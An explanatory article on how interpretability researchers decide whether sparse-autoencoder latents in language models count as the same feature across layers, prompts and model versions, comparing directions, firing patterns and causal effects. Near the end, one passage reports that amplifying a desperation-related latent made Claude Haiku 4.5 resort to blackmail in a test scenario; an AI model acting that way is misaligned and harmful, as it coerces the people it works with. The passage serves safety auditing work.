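# What makes a feature the same feature across a model's layers, prompts and fine-tuning

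## Why "the same feature" needs a rule for comparison

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Much of this work involves finding features, which are properties that a model represents or uses, such as "this text is French". Researchers who have found a feature in one place usually want to follow it to another. They may look for it in a later layer, in a different prompt, or in a fine-tuned copy of the model, which has had further training on new data. A report that "the same feature" appears in both places has no definite meaning until the researchers state how they compared the two, because reasonable methods of comparison can disagree about the same network.

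### Activations and the residual stream

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector of numbers called an activation. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, this vector has 2,304 entries.

The activations that matter most here belong to the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the original token's vector and everything earlier layers have added. Whatever one layer adds therefore stays until a later layer cancels it. This is the main reason to expect a feature to look much the same at neighbouring layers.

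If you rotate the whole stream, and rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model behaves exactly as before, so the architecture gives no coordinate a special meaning. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* finds that some coordinates do stand out in practice, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales each coordinate separately. But the fact that an axis stands out doesn't show which feature it represents, and the architecture doesn't require a feature to keep its direction from one layer to the next.

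### Features and latents

Researchers usually picture a feature as a direction in activation space. If features with directions W₁ and W₂ are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, plus a similar term for every other feature present. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed with small artificial networks that a model can store more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not quite perpendicular, which causes some interference. As a result, inspecting coordinates one at a time can't reveal the features.

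The usual tool for the job is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active units out of a large set. An encoder turns the activation x into a long list of numbers f₁, f₂, and so on, nearly all of them zero. A decoder then forms the reconstruction

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b,

where each dⱼ is a fixed vector and b is a constant. One such unit, with its activation fⱼ and its decoder direction dⱼ, is a latent, and the whole set of latents is a dictionary. For Gemma 2 2B, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, used dictionaries of about 16,000 latents, some seven for every dimension of the activation.

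A latent is a tool's estimate of a feature, and the estimate can be wrong. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, but much of the literature does not. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) deliberately use "feature" for the units of their own tool, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several objects called features, from single neurons to nodes in a circuit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) explain the confusion using a distinction philosophers already draw between a representation's content, which is what it is about, and its vehicle, which is the neuron or direction that carries it.

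"The same feature" can mean the same content (the concept represented) or the same vehicle (the structure that represents it). These differ when a model carries one content in several vehicles. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a structure that tracks a concept and can be used to manipulate it may be only one of many representations of that concept. A shared description therefore does little to establish that two features are the same. In experiments on how a model handles known and unknown entities, *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) compares an SAE latent with a direction in the dense activations that has the same label, and the two behave differently under the same tests.

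Index numbers are even less help than labels. An SAE's reconstruction is a sum over its latents, so their order doesn't matter. Swapping latent 7 with latent 4,012, encoder and decoder parts together, changes neither the SAE's output nor its training loss. Which latent gets which number depends on the random starting values. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, note that researchers usually train a separate SAE on each layer and that matching latents across these SAEs is not straightforward. When Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, paired the latents of successive Gemma 2 layers by number, the paired weights matched poorly. Separate training is still the convention in late 2026, although *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) proposes training each layer's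 latents to predict those of the next layer instead.

### An example in two dimensions

In a network whose activations have two entries, feature u might have the direction (1,0) at layer A and feature v the direction (0,1). If the layers between A and a later layer B rotate every vector by 90 degrees, so that (x,y) becomes (−y,x), then u becomes (0,1) and v becomes (−1,0). An activation with three units of u and one of v is (3,1) at layer A and (−1,3) at layer B.

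A residual stream permits this. The intervening layers only have to add (−4,2) to (3,1), and the corresponding difference to every other vector.

Now someone at layer B finds a feature along (0,1) and asks which feature of layer A it is.

| | Rule that compares coordinates | Rule that follows the computation |
|---|---|---|
| The feature along (0,1) at B | v, which persisted | u, which moved to where v was |
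| Fate of the other feature | Nothing at B points along (1,0), so u is gone or has changed sign | v moved to (−1,0) |
| Strengths in the example activation | u fell from 3 to −1, v rose from 1 to 3 | u stayed at 3, v stayed at 1 |

Both columns describe the same network, and no further measurement of the activations would prove either one wrong. They serve different purposes. Someone who trusts the coordinates when trying to remove v at layer B will subtract along (0,1) and remove u instead. But someone who applies one fixed reader (a vector whose dot product with an activation measures a feature's strength) at every layer needs the coordinate answer, because it gives the values the reader will return.

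A similar disagreement appears in real models during training. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained separate SAEs at seven checkpoints (saved stages of training) of two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, and followed about fifty long-lived features in each. By step 1,000 of 143,000, these features already fired on much the same tokens as they would at the end, but their decoder directions were close to random relative to the final ones. Whether an early feature counts as the same as the final one therefore depends on whether we compare firing patterns or directions.

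Some of the early agreement in firing follows from the method, which linked features across checkpoints by correlating their firing. The method doesn't explain the mismatch in direction, which affects the model's predictions. When Stecher and colleagues put the step-1,000 decoder directions into the smaller model's final SAEs, prediction loss rose by 0.96 nats (units of loss based on the natural logarithm), about as much as when they removed the features.

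Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the two criteria, direction and activation pattern, are independent for SAEs at a single layer. Two latents can share a direction but never fire together, or have perpendicular directions but fire in perfect proportion, even when both SAEs reconstruct the activations without error.

### Transport rules

A site here means the combination of layer, set of prompts and model version in which someone looks for a feature. A transport rule is a stated procedure that takes a feature at one site and returns whatever counts as the same feature at another, which may be one feature, several or none.

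Published rules differ in how many partners they allow a feature. Balagansky and colleagues look for a permutation that matches the latents at two layers one-to-one. Laptev and colleagues pair each latent with the one whose decoder direction is closest, so several latents can share a partner. Javidnia (2026), in *A Gauge Theory of Superposition*, links clusters of contexts within one layer by rectangular matrices of weights, which allow partial matches and features that exist in only one of the two clusters being linked.

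The choice of matching rule limits what a researcher can discover. A permutation assigns every latent a partner, however poor the fit, so a researcher who uses one can't detect that a feature has split or disappeared without adding another criterion. Stecher and colleagues also match latents one to one, but they discard any pair whose firing correlates below 0.5. They need that cut-off to count features as born or dead the way they do.

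What a rule has to work with depends on which part of the site changes:

- **Layer.** The same tokens pass through both sites, so a rule can compare firing token by token. The network also supplies a map of its own, namely whatever the layers in between do to an activation.
- **Prompt.** The weights stay fixed and one SAE can serve both sites, so latent 7 is literally the same unit on each side. The doubt is whether its firing means the same thing in a legal contract as in a Python script, and the two prompts need not have any tokens in common for a direct comparison.
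- **Model version.** Researchers can run identical text through a model before and after fine-tuning, or at two checkpoints. But no computation leads from one version's activations to the other's, so a rule that follows the computation has nothing to follow.

### What can happen to a feature

We can say that a feature persists, splits or vanishes only relative to a rule for comparing features. Let T be a transport rule from site A to site B.

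| Event | Definition |
|---|---|
| Persist | T gives feature f exactly one partner g, and gives g to no other feature |
| Rotate | f persists under T, but a different direction encodes it at B |
| Split | T gives f two or more partners |
| Merge | T gives two or more features the same partner |
| Vanish | T gives f no partner; the mirror case, a feature at B that is nobody's partner, is a birth |
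| Exchange identity | T sends u to g and v to h, while a second criterion, such as coordinates, sends u to h and v to g |

Recognizing that a feature has rotated requires a rule that compares something other than direction. A rule that matches features by direction alone treats a large rotation as one feature disappearing and another appearing. Saying that two features have exchanged identities requires two criteria that match the features differently. The two-dimensional example comes close to such an exchange, because u moves to v's old direction and v moves to the opposite of u's old direction.

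Whether a feature counts as the same across layers depends on the similarity threshold as much as on the definition. Laptev and colleagues call a feature newborn when it resembles nothing in the previous layer's output but does resemble something the current layer has written. They set the similarity threshold separately for each layer, so the same degree of similarity could make a feature newborn at one layer and carried over at another.

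Even the number of features in a network depends on the rule for comparing them. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, imagine two features that run through five layers and a third, computed from them, that runs from the middle layer to the last. Separate SAEs for each layer would list thirteen features, but there are only three if a feature that persists across layers is counted once.

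### Why splitting strains the word "same"

Suppose the dictionary at site A has one latent, p, that fires on all French text. The dictionary at site B instead has c₁, which fires on French news, and c₂, which fires on French fiction. We need a rule for comparison to decide whether p is still there in two parts, and whether each part is the same feature as p.

The latent p can't be identical to both c₁ and c₂, because c₁ and c₂ would then be identical to each other, and they never fire on the same token. Picking one of them as the real p would be arbitrary when both match p equally well. Picking neither would mean that the feature vanished, although B still covers every case that p covered. Treating the pair together as p is consistent, but then the feature persists as a group of latents, and the rule has to compare groups.

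Suvorikova and colleagues quantify the problem in an idealised model. They measure how far two latents fire together on a scale from 0 (never) to 1 (always, and in proportion), and define a latent's energy as its mean squared activation. If two children divide the cases of their parent, p, between them, each child's similarity to p is the square root of its share of p's energy. With an even split, each child has a similarity of 0.71 to p and 0 to the other child. A rule with a cut-off of 0.7 would therefore match p to both children but would not match the children to each other. With a 90/10 split, the similarities to p are 0.95 and 0.32, so under the same rule p would count as having persisted, with a small new latent appearing beside it. Even without splitting, similarity above a cut-off can fail to be transitive, because small changes in direction can add up along a chain of layers.

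Relations weaker than identity avoid the contradiction. A feature can have any number of descendants, and two descendants of one parent need not be the same feature. Laptev and colleagues already use the terms "predecessor" and "descendant". "Counterpart" is looser still, because it comes in degrees and need not be equally strong in both directions.

Suvorikova and colleagues give a case of this last kind. They compared SAEs trained from different random starts on one tiny story-writing model, using optimal transport, a method that matches two weighted collections with the smallest total mismatch and can split one item among several. Two latents from different SAEs both had "mom", "dad" and "my" among their top tokens. On documents about families, the method assigned 98.75% of the first latent's energy to the second, but this accounted for only 54.76% of the second latent's energy. A yes-or-no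 answer to "are these the same feature?" would leave out these proportions.

Williams and colleagues doubt that splitting is an anomaly. They argue that it looks like one only if we assume a network has a single correct decomposition, whereas life scientists study organisms, organs and cells without assuming that only one level is real. If this is right, p and its children may all be valid descriptions at different levels of detail. We would still need experiments to tell whether a given split happened in the model or only in the dictionary.

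Researchers have five main views of what a transport rule should compare. The simplest identifies a feature with a fixed direction, so the feature persists wherever that direction does. The functional view identifies a feature by what it responds to and what it causes, regardless of its direction. On the computational view, a feature at one layer continues as whatever the network's operations turn it into at the next. A fourth approach is to train one shared dictionary on all the sites and treat each of its latents as the same feature at every site. On the local view, comparisons are reliable only between neighbouring sites, and a feature carried around a closed loop of sites may return as a different feature.

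## Identity as a fixed direction

The simplest transport rule looks for the same vector at the next site. Take a latent at layer A with decoder direction d. If the dictionary at layer B contains a latent whose direction d′ is nearly parallel to d, the two count as one feature. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

cos(d, d′) = d·d′ / (‖d‖ ‖d′‖),

which is 1 for parallel vectors, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. It needs only the SAE weights, so a researcher can compare every latent at two layers without running the model on any text. For the same reason, it ignores whether two latents ever fire on the same tokens.

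### Why a direction might persist

The best argument for the rule is that whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there until a later layer cancels it. Suppose the stream at layer A contains three units of d. To move the feature to a new direction, the layers between A and B must add both −3d, which cancels the old copy, and three units of the new direction.

Steering experiments, in which researchers add a vector to the residual stream and measure how the model's output changes, are consistent with a feature keeping the same direction across layers. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) reports that in Gemma 2 9B, adding the decoder direction of a layer-28 latent at earlier layers steered the model about as strongly as adding it at layer 28. So an added vector can persist through the layers in between, but this doesn't establish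 whether the model itself uses that vector for the feature at the earlier layers.

Comparing directions also assumes that the two layers share a coordinate system, and the rotation symmetry of the residual stream seems to threaten this. If each layer could have a rotation of its own, the cosine between a direction at A and a direction at B would mean nothing. But the symmetry allows only one rotation for the whole model. Let R be a rotation matrix and Rᵀ its reverse:

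1. Multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by R, including the one that supplies each token's initial vector. The stream is now Rx instead of x.
2. Multiply every matrix that reads from the stream by Rᵀ. A layer that used to compute Wx now computes WRᵀRx, which is Wx again.
3. Check the normalisation. Many models divide x by the root mean square of its entries before a layer reads it. Rotation doesn't change the length of x, so it doesn't matter whether we rotate or normalise first.

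*SliceGPT* (2024) proves this invariance. The normalisation also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain, and a rotation would mix those coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that we can first fold the gains into the next weight matrix. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1), but *SliceGPT* shows how to rewrite such models in the root-mean-square form.

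Rotating the weights of layer 7 alone changes the model's outputs, because layer 7 no longer uses the same coordinates as the layers before and after it. *ARO* (2026) therefore describes the symmetry as a coupled rotation of all the matrices that touch the stream. A shared rotation preserves dot products, (Rd)·(Rd′) = d·d′, so the cosine between directions at two layers of one model doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. This isn't guaranteed for directions in separately trained models, which may use different coordinates. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that such models differ by exactly this kind of rotation.

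The symmetry also holds in practice. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* found that, in a 200-million-parameter model with a test loss of about 3.02 nats, rotating all the matrices together changed the loss by much less than a new random seed would. Another model in the paper had a different fixed random rotation at every read and write, and it trained as well as an ordinary one. Layers can evidently compute in unrelated coordinates, provided they convert to and from the coordinates of the common stream.

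Shared coordinates let us compare a feature's direction across layers, but that direction may still change. In the two-dimensional example above, every feature changed direction even though both layers used the same coordinates. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) cites recent measurements of real models in which representations rotate from one layer to the next.

### SAE Match: one partner for every latent

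In 2024, Balagansky and colleagues turned the fixed-direction view into a matching procedure called SAE Match, which they tested mainly on Gemma 2 2B.

The procedure first corrects for scale. Each latent in these SAEs has a threshold θ, below which it outputs zero. Activation vectors get longer with depth and the thresholds rise with them, while the decoder vectors stay about the same length. Two latents at different layers can therefore have identical decoder vectors and still add very different amounts to their reconstructions. Balagansky and colleagues correct for this by "folding" the threshold into the weights. They divide a latent's encoder weights and bias by θ, multiply its decoder vector by θ, and set the threshold to 1. This also divides the latent's activation by θ, which cancels the change to the decoder vector, so the SAE's output stays the same.

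The next step is to find the permutation π that minimises the total squared distance between matched vectors,

Σᵢ ‖dᵢ − d′π(i)‖².

Each term expands to ‖dᵢ‖² + ‖d′π(i)‖² − 2dᵢ·d′π(i). A permutation uses every latent exactly once, so the squared lengths have the same sum for every permutation. Minimising the distance therefore means maximising the sum of the dot products, which is a linear assignment problem that standard solvers handle. If the decoder vectors start at unit length, each dot product after folding is the cosine multiplied by both thresholds, so latents with high thresholds affect the matching more.

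Balagansky and colleagues matched features using both encoder and decoder weights in their main runs. Decoder weights alone worked about as well, but encoder weights alone worked poorly.

GPT-4o mini evaluated the matches by comparing the published descriptions of paired latents and rating them as the same, possibly the same or different. Each experiment used about 1,600 ratings along 100 paths through the layers. Folding improved the ratings, and closer pairs tended to have more similar descriptions.

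They also tested the matches by skipping a layer. They encoded the stream at layer t, relabelled the active latents according to the permutation, decoded them with the next layer's decoder, and fed the result to the rest of the model. From layer 10 onward, this did little damage to the model's predictions. However, consecutive activations are similar anyway. By explained variance (the share of the variation in the activations that a reconstruction captures), passing on layer t's own reconstruction with no matching did as well as matching in the later layers and better in the early ones. In a closer test at layers 20 and 21, it also damaged the predictions less. The skipping test is still some evidence for the matches, because a bad permutation would have made the reconstruction much worse.

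SAE Match does poorly in the early layers, where almost no pairs were rated "same" until about layer 10. This is partly because the dictionaries differ in sparsity. The average number of latents active on a token is 141 at layer 2, 59 at layer 3 and 125 at layer 4, and dictionaries that differ this much are hard to match one to one. When Balagansky and colleagues switched to SAEs with more even sparsity, explained variance improved. But the original dictionaries were already fairly even from layer 5 to layer 24, with 68 to 83 active latents, so uneven sparsity can't easily explain the poor ratings at layers 5 to 9. Balagansky and colleagues also suggest that early latents mix several meanings, which would make their descriptions hard to compare.

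The one-to-one requirement can produce bad matches at every depth. Suppose latents p and q at layer A point at 10° and −20° in a plane, and latents r and s at layer B point at 0° and 70°. Pairing p with r and q with s gives cosines of 0.98 and 0, whereas pairing p with s and q with r gives 0.50 and 0.94. The second total is higher, so the permutation matches p to s, which is 60° away, instead of r, which is 10° away. Forcing every latent to match can therefore break up a good pair, as well as assign a partner to a latent that has no real counterpart. Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that some features don't match one-to-one, and they found that reconstructions improved when they relabelled only the closest pairs.

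### Feature Flow: the nearest direction

Laptev and colleagues dropped the one-to-one requirement in a 2025 method usually called Feature Flow. Their rule matches each feature to the one with the nearest direction, so p and q above would both match r. These matches gave higher explained variance than the permutations between layers 14 and 15 of Gemma 2 2B.

Feature Flow also traces which part of a layer a feature came from. A transformer layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Both add their outputs to the stream. Laptev and colleagues take a latent in the stream after a layer and look for its nearest match in the stream before that layer, in the attention output and in the MLP output.

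| Best cosine with the earlier stream | Best cosine with the MLP or attention output | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The layer carried the feature over |
| High | High | The layer processed an existing feature |
| Low | High | The layer created the feature |
| Low | Low | Cosine can't explain where the feature came from |

To test whether these matches reflect causes, they removed a predecessor's contribution at layers 6, 12 and 18 and checked whether the later latent still fired. Removing the nearest predecessor worked better than removing a random one of the five nearest, so the ranking carries causal information. But the matches miss many causes. When a latent had several active predecessors, switching it off usually required removing all of them, and even then it was often as likely to keep firing as to stop. In the texts they sampled, the largest group of latents fired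 with none of their matched predecessors active.

An example from Laptev and colleagues shows how much depends on the threshold. They traced a layer-24 latent for particle physics back through the model. At layer 7, its ancestor has a cosine of 0.30 with the nearest latent in the earlier stream and 0.82 with an MLP latent about datasets. At layer 17, the figures are 0.48 and 0.79. They describe both layers as adding to an existing feature, but in one of their steering experiments they cut chains wherever the cosine with the earlier stream fell below 0.5, which would break this chain at both layers. At layer 0, the chain reaches a latent described as being about neglect or care in family relationships. A nearest neighbour always exists, so the method can keep returning ancestors after the subject has changed.

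Laptev and colleagues tested whether tracing features across layers helps to steer a model. They tried to stop Gemma from writing about scientific concepts after the prompt "I think that the biggest problem of contemporary theoretical physics is". They started with ten relevant latents, traced each one through the layers, and weakened the related latents they found. Weakening latents across many layers suppressed the topic better than weakening only the original ten at the same text quality, and the results depended less on the exact strength of the intervention. When they promoted topics such as weddings or religion, intervening on many layers strengthened the theme but could make the text less coherent.

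This is good evidence that the traced latents are useful for working with a topic, but weaker evidence that they are one feature, because the researchers kept latents whose descriptions stayed relevant and continued searching when the descriptions did not.

### Connections that cosine misses

A high cosine is much more informative than a low one. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) studied how a latent already in the stream and a latent in the MLP's output jointly produce a latent in the stream after the layer. They collected 262,735 such triples between layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M, removed the MLP latent's contribution, and called the effect strong if the later latent's activation changed by at least two standard deviations.

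A strong effect appeared in 70.2% of the triples whose MLP latent and later latent had a cosine of 0.7 or more, compared with 14.5% of all triples. But 88.0% of the 38,125 triples with strong effects had cosines below 0.7 for both possible predecessors, so a researcher who looked only for parallel directions would have missed most of these connections. In 62.1% of the triples with strong effects, both cosines were below 0.4.

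These figures don't measure how often cosine similarity fails to identify a feature that simply carries over, because Droste and colleagues selected triples in which the MLP changes something, where a fixed direction is least likely. In a smaller check on Gemma 3 4B, limited to the 30,000 highest-ranked triples, 53.6% of those with strong effects had both cosines below 0.7.

### Why similarity does not chain

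A feature's directions in the first and last layers can be far apart even when every neighbouring pair of layers matches well. A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26°. Two such turns in the same plane add up to 52°, which lowers the cosine to about 0.62. Even a cosine of 0.99 allows a turn of 8.1° per step, and twelve such turns can add up to 97°.

This is the worst case, where every step turns the vector the same way. If each change instead points in a random direction perpendicular to the current vector, the expected cosine with the original vector after k steps is the single-step cosine raised to the power k.

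| Cosine at each step | Number of steps | Expected cosine with random changes | Lowest possible cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 0.99 | 12 | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 12 | 0.28 | −1 |

A model's layers train together, so we have no particular reason to expect their changes to be random. We have to measure how far features drift.

Balagansky and colleagues match features across distant layers by composing permutations, applying the match from layer A to B and then the match from B to C. As they expected, this worked less well as the distance grew. Starting from layers 10, 12 and 20, the composed matches were adequate for nearby layers but became worse than direct comparisons of the two end layers. Even with direct comparisons, the similarity of the feature descriptions declined gradually, though it remained substantial for about five layers. Laptev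 and colleagues also build long chains from short steps, arguing that meanings change too much for direct matching over long distances. They present the result as a record of how a feature evolves, which is a weaker claim than saying it remains the same feature.

Cao, Do and Thai (2026) give reason to doubt that short steps help. In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, they tested versions of both rules on the residual stream of the 12-layer version of GPT-2, an older model. A language model captioned the latents in 100 sampled pairs and judged whether each pair's captions were similar.

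| Layers compared | Feature Flow, direct | SAE Match, direct | Feature Flow, chained | SAE Match, chained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 66.2% | 55.6% | – | – |
| 5 and 11 | 20.0% | 22.2% | 7.8% | 6.8% |
| 0 and 11 | 12.4% | 10.0% | 5.4% | 6.0% |

Over six layers, comparing the two end layers directly found roughly three times as many similar pairs as following a chain of matches from layer to layer, but neither approach did well. For adjacent layers, nearest cosine did almost as well as the method Cao and colleagues propose, which compares the activations on which latents fire most strongly and scored 68.2%.

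Their results for Gemma 2 2B come from SAEs on the MLP output instead of the residual stream. An MLP output is not a running sum, so the argument that a direction stays until something cancels it doesn't apply. Even between adjacent layers, only 20.4% of the pairs matched by Feature Flow had similar captions, compared with 58.6% for the activation-based method. The two experiments also differ in model and type of SAE, but the gap is what we would expect if fixed directions work because of the residual stream. Chaining made no consistent difference on Gemma.

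Setting a minimum cosine similarity between consecutive vectors wouldn't prevent drift. If the minimum is 0.5, the direction can turn by 60° at each step and be reversed after three steps. To claim that a direction has persisted over many layers, a researcher has to compare the last vector with the first.

Another approach trains dictionaries so that neighbouring layers correspond. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, each layer's decoder predicts the stream at the next layer, and the next layer's encoder takes that prediction as input. A latent can then be linked to one that points in a different direction, so the method doesn't need directions to stay fixed. Across eight language models, it produced stronger correspondence between adjacent layers than comparable methods, but the scores partly reflect the training objective, which directly rewards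 this correspondence. The method still follows features across more distant layers by chaining adjacent links, and a strong link at every step doesn't establish that the first and last latents represent the same thing.

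## Identity as what a feature responds to and what it causes

If a feature's direction changes between two layers but the feature still fires on French text and still makes the model write French, many researchers would call it the same feature. This functional view identifies a feature by the inputs that activate it, its effects on the model's output, or both.

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, work with a definition in which part of a model represents a concept if it activates on instances of the concept and manipulating it changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a reason to put effects first. Training penalises a language model only for its predictions, so the model learns to tell inputs apart only where this helps it predict. In practice, researchers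 rely mostly on inputs, because they can record the activations of thousands of latents at once but need a separate intervention to measure each latent's effects.

### Three measures of similarity

Suvorikova and colleagues define one measure for directions, one for firing and one for effects. Let fⱼ(x) be the activation of latent j on input x, and let dⱼ be its decoder direction, scaled to length 1. Let G be the rest of the network, which turns the activation a into an output such as the scores for each possible next token. Removing latent j's contribution changes the output by

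eⱼ(x) = G(a − fⱼ(x)dⱼ) − G(a).

Writing E[·] for the average over a body of text, the three measures are:

| Measure | Formula | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder similarity | dⱼ·dₖ | The directions of the two latents |
| Co-activation | E[fⱼfₖ] / √(E[fⱼ²] E[fₖ²]) | Their firing across inputs |
| Causal similarity | E[eⱼ·eₖ] / √(E‖eⱼ‖² E‖eₖ‖²) | The changes in output when each is removed |

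All three measures are cosines, taken between two directions, two patterns of firing, or two patterns of output changes. Co-activation runs from 0 to 1 because activations are never negative, while the other two can go down to −1.

As noted earlier, decoder similarity and co-activation are independent. We can build both extremes with activations that have two entries:

- **Same direction, no shared firing.** Every activation lies along (1,0), with varying strength. One latent handles strengths up to 2 and another handles anything stronger, and both have the direction (1,0). Only the first fires on (1,0), and only the second on (3,0). Their cosine is 1 and their co-activation is 0.
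- **Perpendicular directions, identical firing.** Every activation has two equal entries, such as (1,1) or (3,3). One latent supplies the first entry and the other supplies the second, so their directions are (1,0) and (0,1). They always fire together and equally strongly. Their cosine is 0 and their co-activation is 1.

An SAE's encoder determines when a latent fires, and its decoder determines what the latent adds to the reconstruction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how a latent's decoder in a trained SAE can point in the right direction even though the latent almost never fires, because only a few latents can be active at once and others are usually selected instead.

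### When the rest of the network is linear

Causal similarity has a simple relation to firing and direction if the rest of the network is linear, so that one matrix J converts any change in the activation into a change in the output:

1. Removing latent j changes the output by −fⱼJdⱼ.
2. The dot product of the changes for latents j and k is fⱼfₖ(Jdⱼ·Jdₖ). Only fⱼfₖ varies between inputs, so the average is E[fⱼfₖ](Jdⱼ·Jdₖ).
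3. Dividing by the sizes of the two changes, √E[fⱼ²]‖Jdⱼ‖ and √E[fₖ²]‖Jdₖ‖, gives

causal similarity = co-activation × cos(Jdⱼ, Jdₖ).

The cosine here compares the directions after the network has transformed them, which can change the angle between them. If the output is the sum of the activation's two entries, the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same effect. Nearly parallel directions can also have opposite effects. The directions (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.98, which would pass any of the thresholds in the previous section. If the output is the second entry alone, though, removing the latent with the first direction lowers the output, and removing the latent with the second raises it.

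Co-activation also limits how high causal similarity can go. The measure compares effects input by input, and removing an inactive latent changes nothing, even in a nonlinear network. Two latents that never fire on the same token therefore have a causal similarity of 0, even if their effects are identical. For example, if one latent makes the model write "green" in answers to English prompts and another does so for French prompts, their causal similarity is 0. Comparing only what the latents do when active requires a different test, such as steering with each latent separately on the same prompts.

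Real transformers aren't linear, so J varies with the input. Later layers might use two latents only in contexts where both are active. Their causal similarity could then be close to 1 even though they rarely fire together, which the linear formula rules out.

Another problem is that J describes only small changes, and removing a strongly active latent is a large one. Suvorikova and colleagues illustrate this with the output G(z) = z + Kz³. The slope at z = 0 is 1, so the linear formula predicts that subtracting 1 from z changes the output by −1. The true change is −1 − K. If K is −2, the output rises by 1 instead of falling by 1. Checking the curvature at z = 0 wouldn't reveal the problem, because the second derivative there is zero. To limit the error of the linear formula, we have to limit the curvature along the whole path from the original activation to the one without the latent.

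Experiments are therefore needed to find out how often latents with similar directions have similar effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) matches latents between SAEs that started from different random values, and recommends reporting how many matched pairs pass a test of their output effects as well as how many have a high cosine similarity. In DINOv2, a vision model, the share of pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11, possibly because fewer layers remain to transform the directions. The trend may not hold for vision models trained with other objectives.

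### Two latents for "green"

In *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner of Anthropic describe two latents, A and B, that look alike but have different effects. They come from a cross-layer transcoder, an SAE-like tool whose latents read from one layer and write to several later ones. When the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, both latents fired on the same token of the prompt. Both fired most strongly on passages of code about the colour green, and the output tokens they promoted most directly were nearly all words for green. Inhibiting latent A changed nothing, but inhibiting latent B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red".

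Latents A and B differ in which later latents they feed. Latent A connects mainly to latents for hexadecimal colour codes, and latent B mainly to latents for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". The researchers then asked the model for the hex value of green. This time, inhibiting latent A changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

So latent A does affect the output, but not on the grass prompt. Testing a latent's effect on a single prompt can be as misleading as listing its strong activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier studies in which steering effects varied between prompts and were sometimes the opposite of what was intended.

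Goel and colleagues compared the two latents' strongest activations but not their co-activation over a large body of text, so the latents may fire differently on other text. The case does show that the usual summaries of latents can miss a difference in their effects.

They also tested how much those summaries help to predict effects. They assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the latents in each group. Only one latent per group changed the answer to a given prompt. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, the model scored 0.457 when it saw only the strongest activating examples and 0.381 when it also saw a list of connected later latents. The test was small, and the first score was poor partly because the researchers had chosen latents that look alike.

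Confusing such latents could matter for safety work. Goel and colleagues found several latents related to desperation, but only one of them made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a test scenario when amplified. An auditor who used descriptions to choose which latent to monitor could easily have picked one of the others.

### Three latents for "references to coffee"

Ronge and colleagues examined public SAEs for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. More than 150 latents had descriptions that mentioned coffee, and three of them, at layers 6, 19 and 29, had the identical description "references to coffee". Another language model wrote these descriptions from samples of text on which the latents fired.

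The latents at layers 6 and 19 fired on and around the coffee-related words in a paragraph about a café. The layer-29 latent did not, because it responds to the token "coff". The word "coffin" contains that token, but "coffee" is a single token. When the researchers suppressed the layer-29 latent in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin".

The three latents also differed in steering. The researchers amplified each one on the prompt "My favorite drink is", which the unmodified model continued with cocktails:

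| Steering strength | Layer 6 | Layer 19 | Layer 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Still cocktails, with a mention of coffee | No change | Still cocktails |
| 5 | Mostly the word "coffee", repeated | Fluent text about coffee | Still cocktails |
| 10 | Fragments about coffee | Fluent text about coffee | Fluent text about coffee |

The layer-29 latent fires on a particular string of letters and not on ordinary mentions of coffee, yet amplifying it enough makes the model write about coffee. If we identify it by its effects instead of its inputs, it is partly a latent for the drink.

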